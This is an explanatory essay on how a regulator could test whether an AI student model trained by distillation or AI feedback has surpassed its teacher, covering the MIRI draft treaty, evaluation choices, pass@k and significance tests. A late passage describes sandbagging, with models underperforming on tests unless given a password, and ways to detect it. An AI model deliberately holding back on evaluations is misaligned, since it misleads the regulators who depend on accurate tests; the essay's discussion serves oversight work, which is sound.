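# How to decide whether a student AI model has surpassed its teacher when it is better at some tasks and worse at others

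## Why a rule on AI-trained AI needs a test for "surpassed"

AI developers often train one model, the student, on material produced by another, the teacher. They call this distillation when the student is meant to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. They usually do it to save money, because a small student can reproduce much of a large teacher's behaviour and is far cheaper to run. But a student can also be as large as its teacher or larger, and developers also use existing models to help train their successors.

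That last use worries people who think that AI systems improving other AI systems could set off a fast and uncontrolled rise in ability. Some of them want a law or a treaty against it. A ban on all training with AI-made material would prohibit a lot of ordinary engineering, so a natural compromise is to allow such training only while the student stays at or below the teacher's level. But a student may finish training better than its teacher at mathematics, worse at translation and about level at everything else, and the compromise can't be applied to that student until someone decides what "surpassed" means.

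### What a teacher supplies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers (often billions of them) that determine those probabilities. A teacher can contribute to this training in three ways.

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers, often with the step-by-step reasoning that led to them, and trains the student to predict that text token by token, as it would with human writing. This doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, so anyone who can buy answers from a model, including a competitor, can try to distil it.

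A developer with fuller access can use the teacher's probabilities. Text records only the token that came out, whereas the probabilities also record how close the alternatives came. The standard training objective here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions. Writing p(w) for the teacher's probability of token w and q(w) for the student's, it is

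D = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) ),

summed over all tokens. D reaches its minimum of zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. So the objective gives no credit for improving on the teacher, and a departure towards a better answer counts as an error like any other. That sounds like a firm ceiling, but it binds only on the prompts in the training set. A student that also learned from other data may know things the teacher does not.

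With AI feedback, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them or picks the better of two. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then trains the student to give answers more like those the teacher rated highly. The teacher never demonstrates the task, and recognising a good proof can be easier than writing one, so the student may learn to produce work that the teacher could grade but not produce.

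Even when a student is trained only on its teacher's text, the teacher's ability does not reliably limit the student's if the developer filters that text. Suppose a teacher solves a type of math problem on 30% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, eight of them include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. A developer can use an automatic checker to discard the wrong attempts, which leaves correct solutions to nearly every problem. A student trained on these solutions may well beat 30%, even though the teacher wrote every word of them. Whether the student is a copy of the teacher or an improvement on it depends partly on a filtering step that an outside inspector could easily overlook.

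### Spreading an ability or creating one

These practices are hard to classify because they raise two separate concerns. The first is spread, since a weak student that learns part of a strong teacher's ability leaves the best model in the world no better than before but gives more people something close to it. The second is self-improvement, which the process starts to resemble when a student surpasses its teacher, because the student is then the best model, at least in its family, and can serve as the next teacher.

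Google DeepMind describes the risk from models that can speed up AI progress as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", a phrase quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that covers both worries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats them separately in an essay described in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He proposes a crackdown on distillation, alongside chip export controls and tighter security at US laboratories, to hold back Chinese developers. His limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to automate AI development, belongs to a different part of the plan, a deal with China. A developer who distilled a teacher into a better student would plausibly fall under both the crackdown and the limit.

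Proposals against self-improvement are often worded too broadly to separate the cases. Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, reports that the US congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Whether the ban covered a model taught by a different model would depend on how the bill defined self-improvement. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years, includes the condition "No AIs improving other AIs", and readers disputed what this covers when the plan appeared online. One objected that the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. A co-author replied that it applies only to "found systems", which come out of mathematical optimisation, and not to software that humans wrote. The response was that this still describes nearly every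 useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

The rejoinder seems right for distillation. Teacher and student are both found systems, so the definition cannot distinguish a cheap copy of last year's model from a successor to this year's. A threshold at the teacher's level could separate them, which is its main appeal.

### The MIRI draft agreement

One of the most fully drafted restrictions comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty works mainly by restricting training compute, measured in FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer).

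| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, aimed at models older than the agreement | Ban |

Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training on large datasets. The separate limit exists because many older models are already public. Nobody can stop people from using these models, but a treaty can try to stop large modifications to them.

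Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's limit well below what the largest developers were already using, to leave a margin against better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues kept the 10^24 and 10^22 figures in the conference version of July 2026.

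Compute limits alone would become less effective over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve, by about threefold each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. They therefore add two controls on methods. The first is a list of approved techniques, which a Coalition Technical Body would maintain. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over all its training code and data beforehand, and inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on the list. Scher and colleagues leave it to the body to decide which techniques to approve.

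The second control, in Article VIII, restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, where the improvement would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required. The Technical Body would sort such research into a monitored class and a forbidden one. The draft also defines "methods used to create frontier models". This definition is directly relevant to teachers and students because it includes post-training and names data generation alongside data curation and training algorithms. Article VIII of the 2025 report does not use the defined term, but the version of *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does. That version sets a much lower bar, restricting any improvement to those methods that would raise either model capabilities or the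 efficiency of AI development.

### Where distillation falls in the draft

Scher and colleagues do not mention distillation, teacher models or synthetic data in the report, so distillation falls under the general rules, which treat it unevenly.

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the compute used to train a student on its teacher's output counts. The teacher's compute apparently does not, at least when the teacher writes the training text in advance, because producing text changes no parameters. A developer could therefore run a permitted older model for months to build a dataset and declare only the much smaller amount of compute used to train on it. The definition is unclear on whether to count AI feedback, where the scoring happens inside the training loop.

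That job can be very small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Fine-tuning an existing model of 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens of a teacher's reasoning would then take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the level at which monitoring begins. That figure does not depend on how strong the teacher or the resulting student is.

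Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, whether training is allowed depends on the list of approved techniques. But fine-tuning on model-written text is the same technique whether the student ends up worse or better than its teacher, so the list must allow both outcomes or neither, unless the Technical Body attaches conditions. The research article has a similar problem. Running a known distillation recipe probably doesn't count as research, while finding a recipe that produces much stronger students probably does. If the website's definition matches the one in the report, its wording would restrict better ways of generating training data even when they improve efficiency only modestly. A laboratory could then be free to use an old recipe that happens to produce a student better than its teacher, but barred from refining one that produces only cheaper copies.

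The draft regulates inputs and never compares a student with its teacher. It explains that limiting training by the capabilities of the resulting system would be preferable, but that compute has to serve as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained.

A rule against surpassing the teacher has a milder form of the same problem. The teacher already exists, so a regulator can measure the limit in advance, and only how capable the student is remains unknown until training is under way. The draft already gives the Technical Body some ways to find this out. It may demand checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training), order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities, and require tests of finished models, chiefly to revise the compute thresholds. But the draft doesn't require anyone to compare the results with another model's.

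A test at the end of training comes too late to prevent a student that is far ahead of its teacher. Scher and colleagues stress this problem with tests in another context. They want to stop before a dangerous system has been trained, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. Comparing the student with its teacher at checkpoints during training would limit how far ahead it gets. Some overshoot seems tolerable if the teacher is well short of dangerous, but much less so if it is close.

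### Five readings of "surpassed"

A student model has trained on text, probabilities or feedback from a particular teacher. Testers give both models the same tasks under the same conditions, and the student does better on some and worse on others. Whether it has surpassed the teacher depends on what "surpassed" means, and the word could mean at least five things.

1. Ahead on any task: one test on which the student reliably beats the teacher is enough.
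2. Ahead on every task: the student must win across the board. A slightly looser version, dominance, asks that it be at least as good on every test and better on one or more.
3. Ahead overall: the testers combine the results into a single score, and the higher score wins.
4. Ahead in effective compute: the testers estimate how much training compute a fixed reference method would need to reach each model's performance, and compare the two amounts.
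5. Ahead in dangerous abilities: only tasks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattack or automated AI research count, and the student may be as good as it likes at the rest.

Take an invented pair of models with four test scores each, in percent.

| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 75 |
| Programming | 70 | 74 |
| Translation | 85 | 70 |
| Laboratory virology | 40 | 38 |

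If these differences are real and not noise, the student has surpassed its teacher on the first reading but not on the second. The student's plain average is higher, at 64.25 to the teacher's 63.75, but if translation counts twice, its average is lower, at 65.4 to 68. If virology is the only dangerous ability in the set, the student is below the line on the fifth reading, regardless of its gains in mathematics. The effective-compute reading can't be applied with these numbers alone, because it requires a record of how the reference method's scores rise with compute.

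The choice among the readings also affects how easy the rule is to follow and to evade. A developer who meant only to make a cheap copy could break the rule under the "any task" reading if the student happened to beat its teacher at one task. Under "every task", a developer could keep a much stronger student legal by leaving it worse than its teacher at translation.

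## Fixing the comparison: which teacher, which student, under what conditions

All five readings start from test scores, which depend on decisions testers make beforehand. The verdict can reverse based on which model counts as the teacher, who marks the answers, how many attempts the models get, or how much effort goes into bringing out each model's best work.

### The raw teacher or the fine-tuned one

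Developers often fine-tune a large general model for a particular job before they distil it, so either the original or the fine-tuned model could count as the teacher. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this for medical tasks, most of them in Japanese, in *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the teacher. They then trained a related 3-billion-parameter student on the correct answers and the probabilities from successive saved versions of the teacher. Scores run from 0 to 1.

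| Test | Raw teacher | Fine-tuned teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (Japanese) | 0.453 | 0.547 | 0.523 |
| Biomedical questions (English) | 0.752 | 0.792 | 0.766 |
| Finding medical terms, exact match | 0.251 | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| Finding medical terms, partial match | 0.443 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Classifying adverse events | 0.144 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Cancer staging | 0.554 | 0.677 | 0.600 |
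| Classifying diseases | 0.637 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.462 | 0.773 | 0.763 |

The student beats the raw teacher on every row, so it has surpassed that teacher even on the strictest reading. It trails the fine-tuned teacher on average and on four of the seven scores, and one of its three wins is by 0.001.

The fine-tuned teacher is the better choice because it produced the probabilities that the student learned from. A comparison with the raw teacher mostly measures the benefit of training on the tasks. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model without distillation, and it averaged 0.655, already far above the raw teacher. But this choice lets developers move the limit, since further training of the teacher raises the level that its student may reach.

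The student needs an equally exact definition. Feng and colleagues distilled task by task, tuned the settings for each task, and reported the best-performing checkpoint. That is reasonable in a paper about training methods, but the last column probably describes several specialised students as a result. Picking the best checkpoint also inflates the student's scores if the same questions are used to select and grade it. A regulator would want scores for one saved model, chosen before anyone sees the test results.

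### One teacher or several

Some students have more than one teacher. A developer trains several specialists from the same starting model, then has the student answer questions in every subject and imitate the probabilities given by that subject's specialist. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* with five specialists in tasks that combine images and text, and tested all the models on 19 benchmarks. The table shows the specialist with the best average, each specialist's score on its own subject, and two students that began from different starting models.

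| | Science and maths | Questions about images | Documents and charts | Locating items on a screen | Physical surroundings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document specialist | 71.5 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 53.3 | 68.4 |
| Each specialist on its own subject | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Student begun from a model trained on pooled data | 70.6 | 63.3 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
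| Student begun from a merger of the specialists | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |

The student that started from pooled data surpasses each of its five teachers on average score, but it scores below each teacher on that teacher's own subject. The half-point deficit on physical surroundings could be noise, because subject scores moved by up to 0.7 points when Chang and colleagues re-tested the same models. The student that started from the merged model did beat one specialist teacher on that teacher's own subject, by 1.1 points.

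A student taught by several specialists does not always outperform, even on average, one taught by the best single specialist. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain with three sizes of Qwen3.5 model. Feedback on following instructions varied much more than feedback on mathematics and dominated the training, so the student picked up little of the mathematics specialist's advantage.

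Whether to compare the student with each teacher separately or with the best teacher in each subject depends on what the rule is for. Someone with all five specialists can already send each question to the right one and score about 70.9, so on these tests neither student adds an ability that its developer lacked. That favours comparing the student with the whole panel of teachers. But one broad model might do better than any arrangement of specialists on a job that mixes subjects, such as reading a chart on a screen and then doing the mathematics, so testers who use the panel should include some mixed tasks.

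### The immediate teacher or a frozen baseline

Test scores are noisy, so a workable rule would probably let a student exceed its teacher by a small margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points on a capability index, a single number for general ability, and the first teacher scores 100. Its student may score up to 102. If that student then teaches the next, the next may score up to 104, and after n generations the limit is 100 + 2n. The tenth student could therefore score 120 even though every student stayed within the margin.

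Freezing the baseline closes this gap. If the regulator compares every student with the original model, which scored 100, the second student breaches the limit with its score of 104.

Abilities can also grow when students never surpass their teachers on average. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) started from a checkpoint that averaged 70.10 across six subjects. They trained six specialists from it, which averaged 73.67 on their own subjects, and distilled these into a single student. The student averaged slightly less, 73.57, though it beat the perception specialist by 62.90 to 61.63. It was still about 3.5 points better than the original checkpoint, and the developer could branch new specialists from it and repeat the cycle. Most of the progress comes while the specialists are training, and comparing students only with their immediate teachers leaves out that step.

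Liang and colleagues report that the student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' gain over the starting checkpoint. This percentage, called gap closure, depends on the baseline. It would be about 99% if measured from the older public model behind that checkpoint, which scored 61.47. But for any baseline that scores below the teacher, gap closure exceeds 100% only when the student outscores the teacher, so changing the baseline cannot change which of them is ahead.

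The main drawback of a frozen baseline is that it goes out of date. Once developers have lawfully built better models by other means, a baseline from several years earlier would forbid even cheap copies of them. The regulator could raise the baseline on a schedule, so that growth wouldn't depend on how quickly developers can train new generations. If the baseline rose 2 points a year, training a new generation every month would gain developers nothing extra, whereas under the immediate-teacher rule it could add 24 points in a year. The regulator should also keep a working copy of the baseline model, because an old score is hard to compare with results from new tests and better tools.

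### Who marks the answers

No student can outscore its teacher when the teacher's own answers are the answer key, because the teacher automatically gets full marks. Evaluators may use this key anyway because the teacher is already on hand and costs little to run. Suppose the teacher is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the student gives the same answers except on 12 of the teacher's 20 mistakes, which it corrects. The student is right on 92 questions, but marked against the teacher's answers it scores 88 and the teacher scores 100.

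Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this problem mathematically. For each input there is a true value t₀, the teacher's output t and the student's output s. They define the student's error against the teacher and its error against the truth as

E(t, s) = ½ · mean[(t − s)²] and E(t₀, s) = ½ · mean[(t₀ − s)²].

Ordinary distillation reduces the first, while the user cares about the second. The gap between them is Δ = E(t₀, s) − E(t, s). Writing t₀ − s as (t₀ − t) + (t − s) and expanding the square gives

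Δ = E(t₀, t) + mean[(t₀ − t)(t − s)],

where E(t₀, t) is the teacher's own error. If the student imitates perfectly, s equals t, the last term disappears, and the gap is exactly the teacher's error.

The formula also gives a condition for surpassing the teacher. The student is more accurate when E(t₀, s) is smaller than E(t₀, t), which works out as

mean[(t₀ − t)(s − t)] > E(t, s).

To surpass its teacher, a student has to disagree with it in ways that bring the student closer to the truth. Suppose the true answer to a question is 10 and the teacher answers 8. If error is half the squared difference, a student that answers 9 and one that answers 7 both have an error of 0.5 against the teacher. Against the truth, the first student has an error of 0.5, the second has 4.5, and the teacher has 2. Measuring only how closely the students imitate the teacher would not show that the first is better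 than the teacher and the second is worse.

Hara and Hino then study small neural networks in which the truth contains a factor that the teacher cannot represent. As they strengthen that factor, the student's error against the teacher stays the same throughout training, but its error against the truth keeps rising, especially when the truth is more complex. In the worst case they plot, the gap reaches about 0.27.

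No student in this set-up can recover the missing factor, because nothing in its training contains it. Hara and Hino cite earlier work on simpler models, which found that a student can become more accurate than its teacher when the teacher's errors are random, since random errors can average out. Real teachers presumably make both random errors and errors caused by missing factors.

Answers should be graded independently of both the teacher and the student, by running tests on programs, checking mathematical answers by computer, or asking human experts. Open-ended work is harder to grade, and developers often use another model as the judge. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, while their student and specialists all descend from an earlier Qwen model. A judge from the same family may share the teacher's blind spots, so a model from a different developer seems safer, with people checking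 a sample of its judgments.

### How many tries, and with what tools

Suppose a test has 100 problems. The student always solves the same 50 and never solves the others. The teacher can solve 80, with a 40% chance of solving each one on any given try. If a problem counts as solved when at least one try succeeds, and the tries are independent, the teacher's expected score after k tries per problem is 80 × (1 − 0.6^k).

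| Tries per problem | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32 |
| 2 | 50 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 50 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 79.5 |

The student is well ahead when each model gets one try, narrowly behind with two and far behind with ten. Researchers call this measure pass@k, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems, where p is the chance of solving a given problem on a single try.

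In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of themselves trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program does the scoring, so this training has no separate teacher. In effect, the base model is the first teacher, because the student starts by learning from the base model's successful attempts.

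Yue and colleagues tested several model families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. Over a training run, the one-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the 256-try score fell. They concluded that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but taught them no new kinds of reasoning.

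Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every number of tries. This shows that the student gained new abilities from its teacher, but we can't tell whether it surpassed the teacher, because DeepSeek-R1 was not in the comparison.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports a similar crossover for a small model with unusually long reinforcement training. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of questions in one try, against 4% for its base model, but with 1,024 tries per question the base model led 40% to 30%. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model led 93.3% to 83.3% with 8,192 tries per question.

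Dragoi and colleagues object that allowing a huge number of tries rewards luck. One of their test sets has only 30 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries more than 99.9% of the time. They propose counting only the problems a model solves at or above a chosen success rate. With that rate set at 80%, a base model covered about 1% of the problems in five mathematical tasks, and the best trained model about 23%. In the invented case above, the teacher leads by 80 to 50 at any required rate up to 40%, but the student leads by 50 to 0 at any higher rate.

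But guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest mathematics problems it had answered, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Later replies dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot extend the range of problems a model can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves once in eight tries is almost certain to be solved within 256. More training on that problem cannot raise the 256-try score, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, so the model solves fewer other problems. When they tracked individual problems, some that the base model had never solved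 became solvable but a larger number stopped being solvable, so a falling total can hide real gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a frozen base model to sort the problems, and traces the losses to those that the base model solves only occasionally.

A small amount of teaching changes the result further. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five small models worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability, then trained them with reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. The average score with 256 tries per problem rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The new models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 tries at a problem.

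All these experiments used fairly small models, so they don't establish how much the largest ones gain. Regulators should report results for more than one number of tries. The score over many tries is fairer when someone can easily recognise a correct result, such as a program that runs. It also indicates how much good training data a model could supply to the next student. The score on one try matters more when nobody can check the answer, or when the work has many steps that all have to go right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes 50 steps in a row about 0.5% of the time, but at 99% per step it does so about 60% of the time. So a student that is only more reliable than its teacher may still be able to do jobs the teacher could not.

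When models can use tools, the evaluator must also choose how many tool calls to allow in each attempt. Some questions need two searches, the second depending on what the first found, so no number of one-search attempts will answer them. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of tries and the number of searches allowed in each. With 64 tries of up to five searches, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions and its base model solved 77. The trained model's lead grew with the number of tries. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84. A lead of four questions is small, but the trend is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, so results from plain question-answering may not carry over to models that use tools.

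Giving both models the same number of attempts can also mean spending more on one than the other. If the student costs a tenth as much to run, ten student attempts cost the same as one teacher attempt. Testers can hold either the number of attempts or the spending constant, but they should decide which in advance.

### Bringing out each model's best

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated tries or light training. Giving both models the same prompt may favour one of them. Yue and colleagues gave the base models the prompt used in the trained models' reinforcement learning, and left out the worked examples that testers usually add for base models. The trained models were already used to that prompt, while the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This probably exaggerated the trained models' lead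 on one try. It also makes the base models' lead on many tries more convincing, because the prompt put them at a disadvantage.

A poorly prompted teacher makes the student look better than it is. In the Fujitsu experiment, the teacher scored 0.144 on classifying adverse events before fine-tuning and 0.813 after. Some of that gain may come from new medical knowledge, and some may come only from familiarity with the categories and the answer format. If that familiarity explains much of the gain, a better prompt would have narrowed the student's lead over the original teacher without any training.

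A fairer standard gives each model the same hours of work and computing budget, spent on whatever suits that model. A developer that wants its student to stay under the limit set by the teacher has a reason to work hard to bring out the teacher's best performance and put less effort into the student's. It could even train the teacher on the test questions, which would raise that limit without making the teacher more capable. An outside team should therefore test both models, on questions that neither has seen.

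The opposite problem is a student that holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train a model to fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a password, or a model might recognise a test and underperform even though nobody intended it to. Suppose the teacher scores 70 and the student could score 75 but holds back on 10 questions, getting them wrong. The student then scores 65 and appears weaker than the teacher. Giving it extra attempts won't raise its score if it fails those questions every time.

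Testers have some ways to catch this. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25%, so a model that reliably scores 10% must be steering away from the correct answers. A careful model would avoid such an obvious sign, so testers can also fine-tune the student briefly on correct answers to similar questions. A sudden jump in its score suggests the student already had the ability, because a few examples are usually not enough to teach it. This isn't proof, because Cai and colleagues also supplied only a few worked solutions, which together with reinforcement learning appear to have given the models abilities they had lacked. The teacher should get the same brief training, and testers should report both models' scores before and after it.

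### A protocol to fix in advance

Before testing begins, the regulator and the developer should agree in writing on the following points.

1. **Models.** The teacher is the exact version that supplied the training material, including any fine-tuning. The student is one saved model.
2. **Several teachers.** Compare the student with each teacher overall and with the best teacher in each subject, and state which comparison decides.
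3. **Baseline.** Store a frozen model, set the total margin that any later student may have over it, and publish the dates on which the baseline can change.
4. **Answer key.** Neither the teacher nor a close relative of it marks the answers.
5. **Attempts.** Set two numbers of tries, one of them being a single try, along with the tools, the rounds of tool use and the length of answer allowed. If running costs differ widely, add a comparison at equal cost.
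6. **Elicitation.** An outside team spends the same budget on each model, including brief fine-tuning. If it finds evidence that the student is holding back, the student does not pass until someone has explained it.
7. **Conflicting results.** Decide now what happens if the student leads on one try and trails on many. If the rule exists to prevent self-improvement, a lead on either should count.

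## Comparing the two models task by task

Once the protocol is settled, testers can run both models on a set of tests and record each score separately. This record is the models' capability profile. The profile below is for an invented student that later sections also use. All its scores are fictional and in percent.

| Test | Student before training | Teacher | Student after training | Student's lead |
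|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| Coding | 40 | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Factual knowledge | 60 | 80 | 62 | −18 |
| Long tasks | 20 | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 30 | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Cyber tasks | 12 | 30 | 26 | −4 |

Long tasks are jobs with many steps that would take a person several hours. The biology questions are about why a laboratory procedure failed, and the cyber tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in practice systems.

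A test can't show which model is better at a task if both score 98% or both score 2%, so testers need questions that are moderately difficult for both models. They should also keep each model's result on every question, because the totals alone are not enough to work out whether a lead is just due to chance.

The invented student's mix of strong mathematics and weak factual knowledge is realistic. In on-policy distillation, a common method, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, trained one teacher to memorise the answers to 809 questions about recent events and another to solve competition mathematics. They distilled each into a copy of the same 4-billion-parameter student. The mathematics student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, while its teacher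 scored 43.8%. The factual student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher scored 84.6% on the same questions.

Tang and Yang trace the difference to the training objective. The Kullback–Leibler formula given earlier weights each token by the teacher's probability, but on-policy distillation usually swaps the two models and weights by the student's. If the student gives the right answer almost no probability, that answer adds almost nothing to the sum, so training discourages the student's wrong guesses without pointing it to the right one. In an artificial task where the facts were random lookup tables, going back to weighting by the teacher's probability raised one student's recall from 11% to 54%. Changing a line or two of training code can therefore give students of the same teacher quite different profiles.

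### Dominance

Dominance is the looser version of the "every task" reading because it allows ties. If sᵢ is the student's score on test i and tᵢ is the teacher's, the student dominates when sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i and sᵢ > tᵢ for at least one. In the invented example, the student leads on three tests and trails on three, so neither model dominates.

Leaving ties aside, six tests can produce 2^6 = 64 patterns of wins and losses, and in only two of them does one model win all six. The patterns aren't equally likely, because abilities tend to rise together and a far stronger model often wins everything. But a rule for deciding whether the student has surpassed the teacher matters most when the two models are close, and in that case testers should expect a mixed result.

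The number of tests also affects the verdict. An extra test can end the student's dominance, but can create it only if the models tie on every other test. Under the "any task" rule, an extra test can only give the student another chance to win. A developer who wanted to avoid a finding that the student had surpassed its teacher under a dominance rule could propose a test of obscure facts. Under the "any task" rule, an opponent could split mathematics into algebra, geometry and probability and look for one where the student leads. Someone other than the developer should fix the list of tests before training starts.

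### Gap closure

Dominance ignores where the student started, which gap closure takes into account:

gap closure = (student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student).

| Test | Student's gain | Teacher's head start | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32 | 20 | 160% |
| Coding | 24 | 20 | 120% |
| Factual knowledge | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Long tasks | 18 | 30 | 60% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 14 | 10 | 140% |
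| Cyber tasks | 14 | 18 | 78% |

In this table, the measure adds little to the plain scores when it is above 100%, but it is more useful below 100%. On cyber tasks the student remains behind its teacher, but training more than doubled its score, from 12 to 26. A rule against surpassing the teacher would not cover that gain at all, though the gain would matter to someone worried about the spread of abilities.

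The ratio becomes unstable when the teacher's head start is small. If the untrained student had scored 38 on biology instead of 30, its gain would be 6 points and the teacher's head start 2, for a gap closure of 300%. If the teacher then scored 39 on a re-test, the gap closure would be 600%. A teacher score of 37 would make it −600%, and a score of 38 would leave it undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Differences of a point or two are ordinary noise on a test of a few hundred questions, so testers should always report the plain scores alongside the ratio, and omit the ratio where the head start is small.

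An older measure looks similar and can cause confusion. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied large students trained on the answers of much weaker teachers, and reported the "performance gap recovered". A later paper, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), writes it as

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the same large model trained on correct answers. The bottom of this scale is the teacher, so any value above zero means that the student has passed it. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with a training term that rewarded confidence in its own answers. A gap closure of 80% would put a student behind its teacher, but a PGR of 80% puts it far ahead.

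### Whether a lead is real

The invented student leads by 4 points on biology. Suppose the test has 200 questions, which both models answered.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 60 | 28 |
| Student wrong | 20 | 92 |

The 152 questions on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. The evidence is in the other 48, which split 28 to 20. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the usual measure of surprise is

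z = (28 − 20) / √(28 + 20) = 8 / 6.93 ≈ 1.15.

Researchers conventionally require a z of at least 1.96, which two equally good models would reach in either direction only about 5% of the time. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 20 in roughly 30% of tests, so this lead could easily be luck.

McNemar's test compares two models on the problems that only one of them solves. A small set of problems can be enough if these disagreements are lopsided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where one method alone succeeds on 8 and the other alone on 1. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

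*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question in this way. Treating the two biology scores as unrelated would give the lead a standard error (its typical random error) of 4.9 points. Pairing the questions lowers it to about 3.5, because many of the same questions are hard for both models.

Confirming a 4-point lead takes a much longer test. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions and the true lead is δ, the number of questions needed is about

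n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it exists. With d = 0.24 and δ = 0.04, n is about 1,170. Detecting a 2-point lead would require an n of about 4,700, since halving the lead roughly quadruples n.

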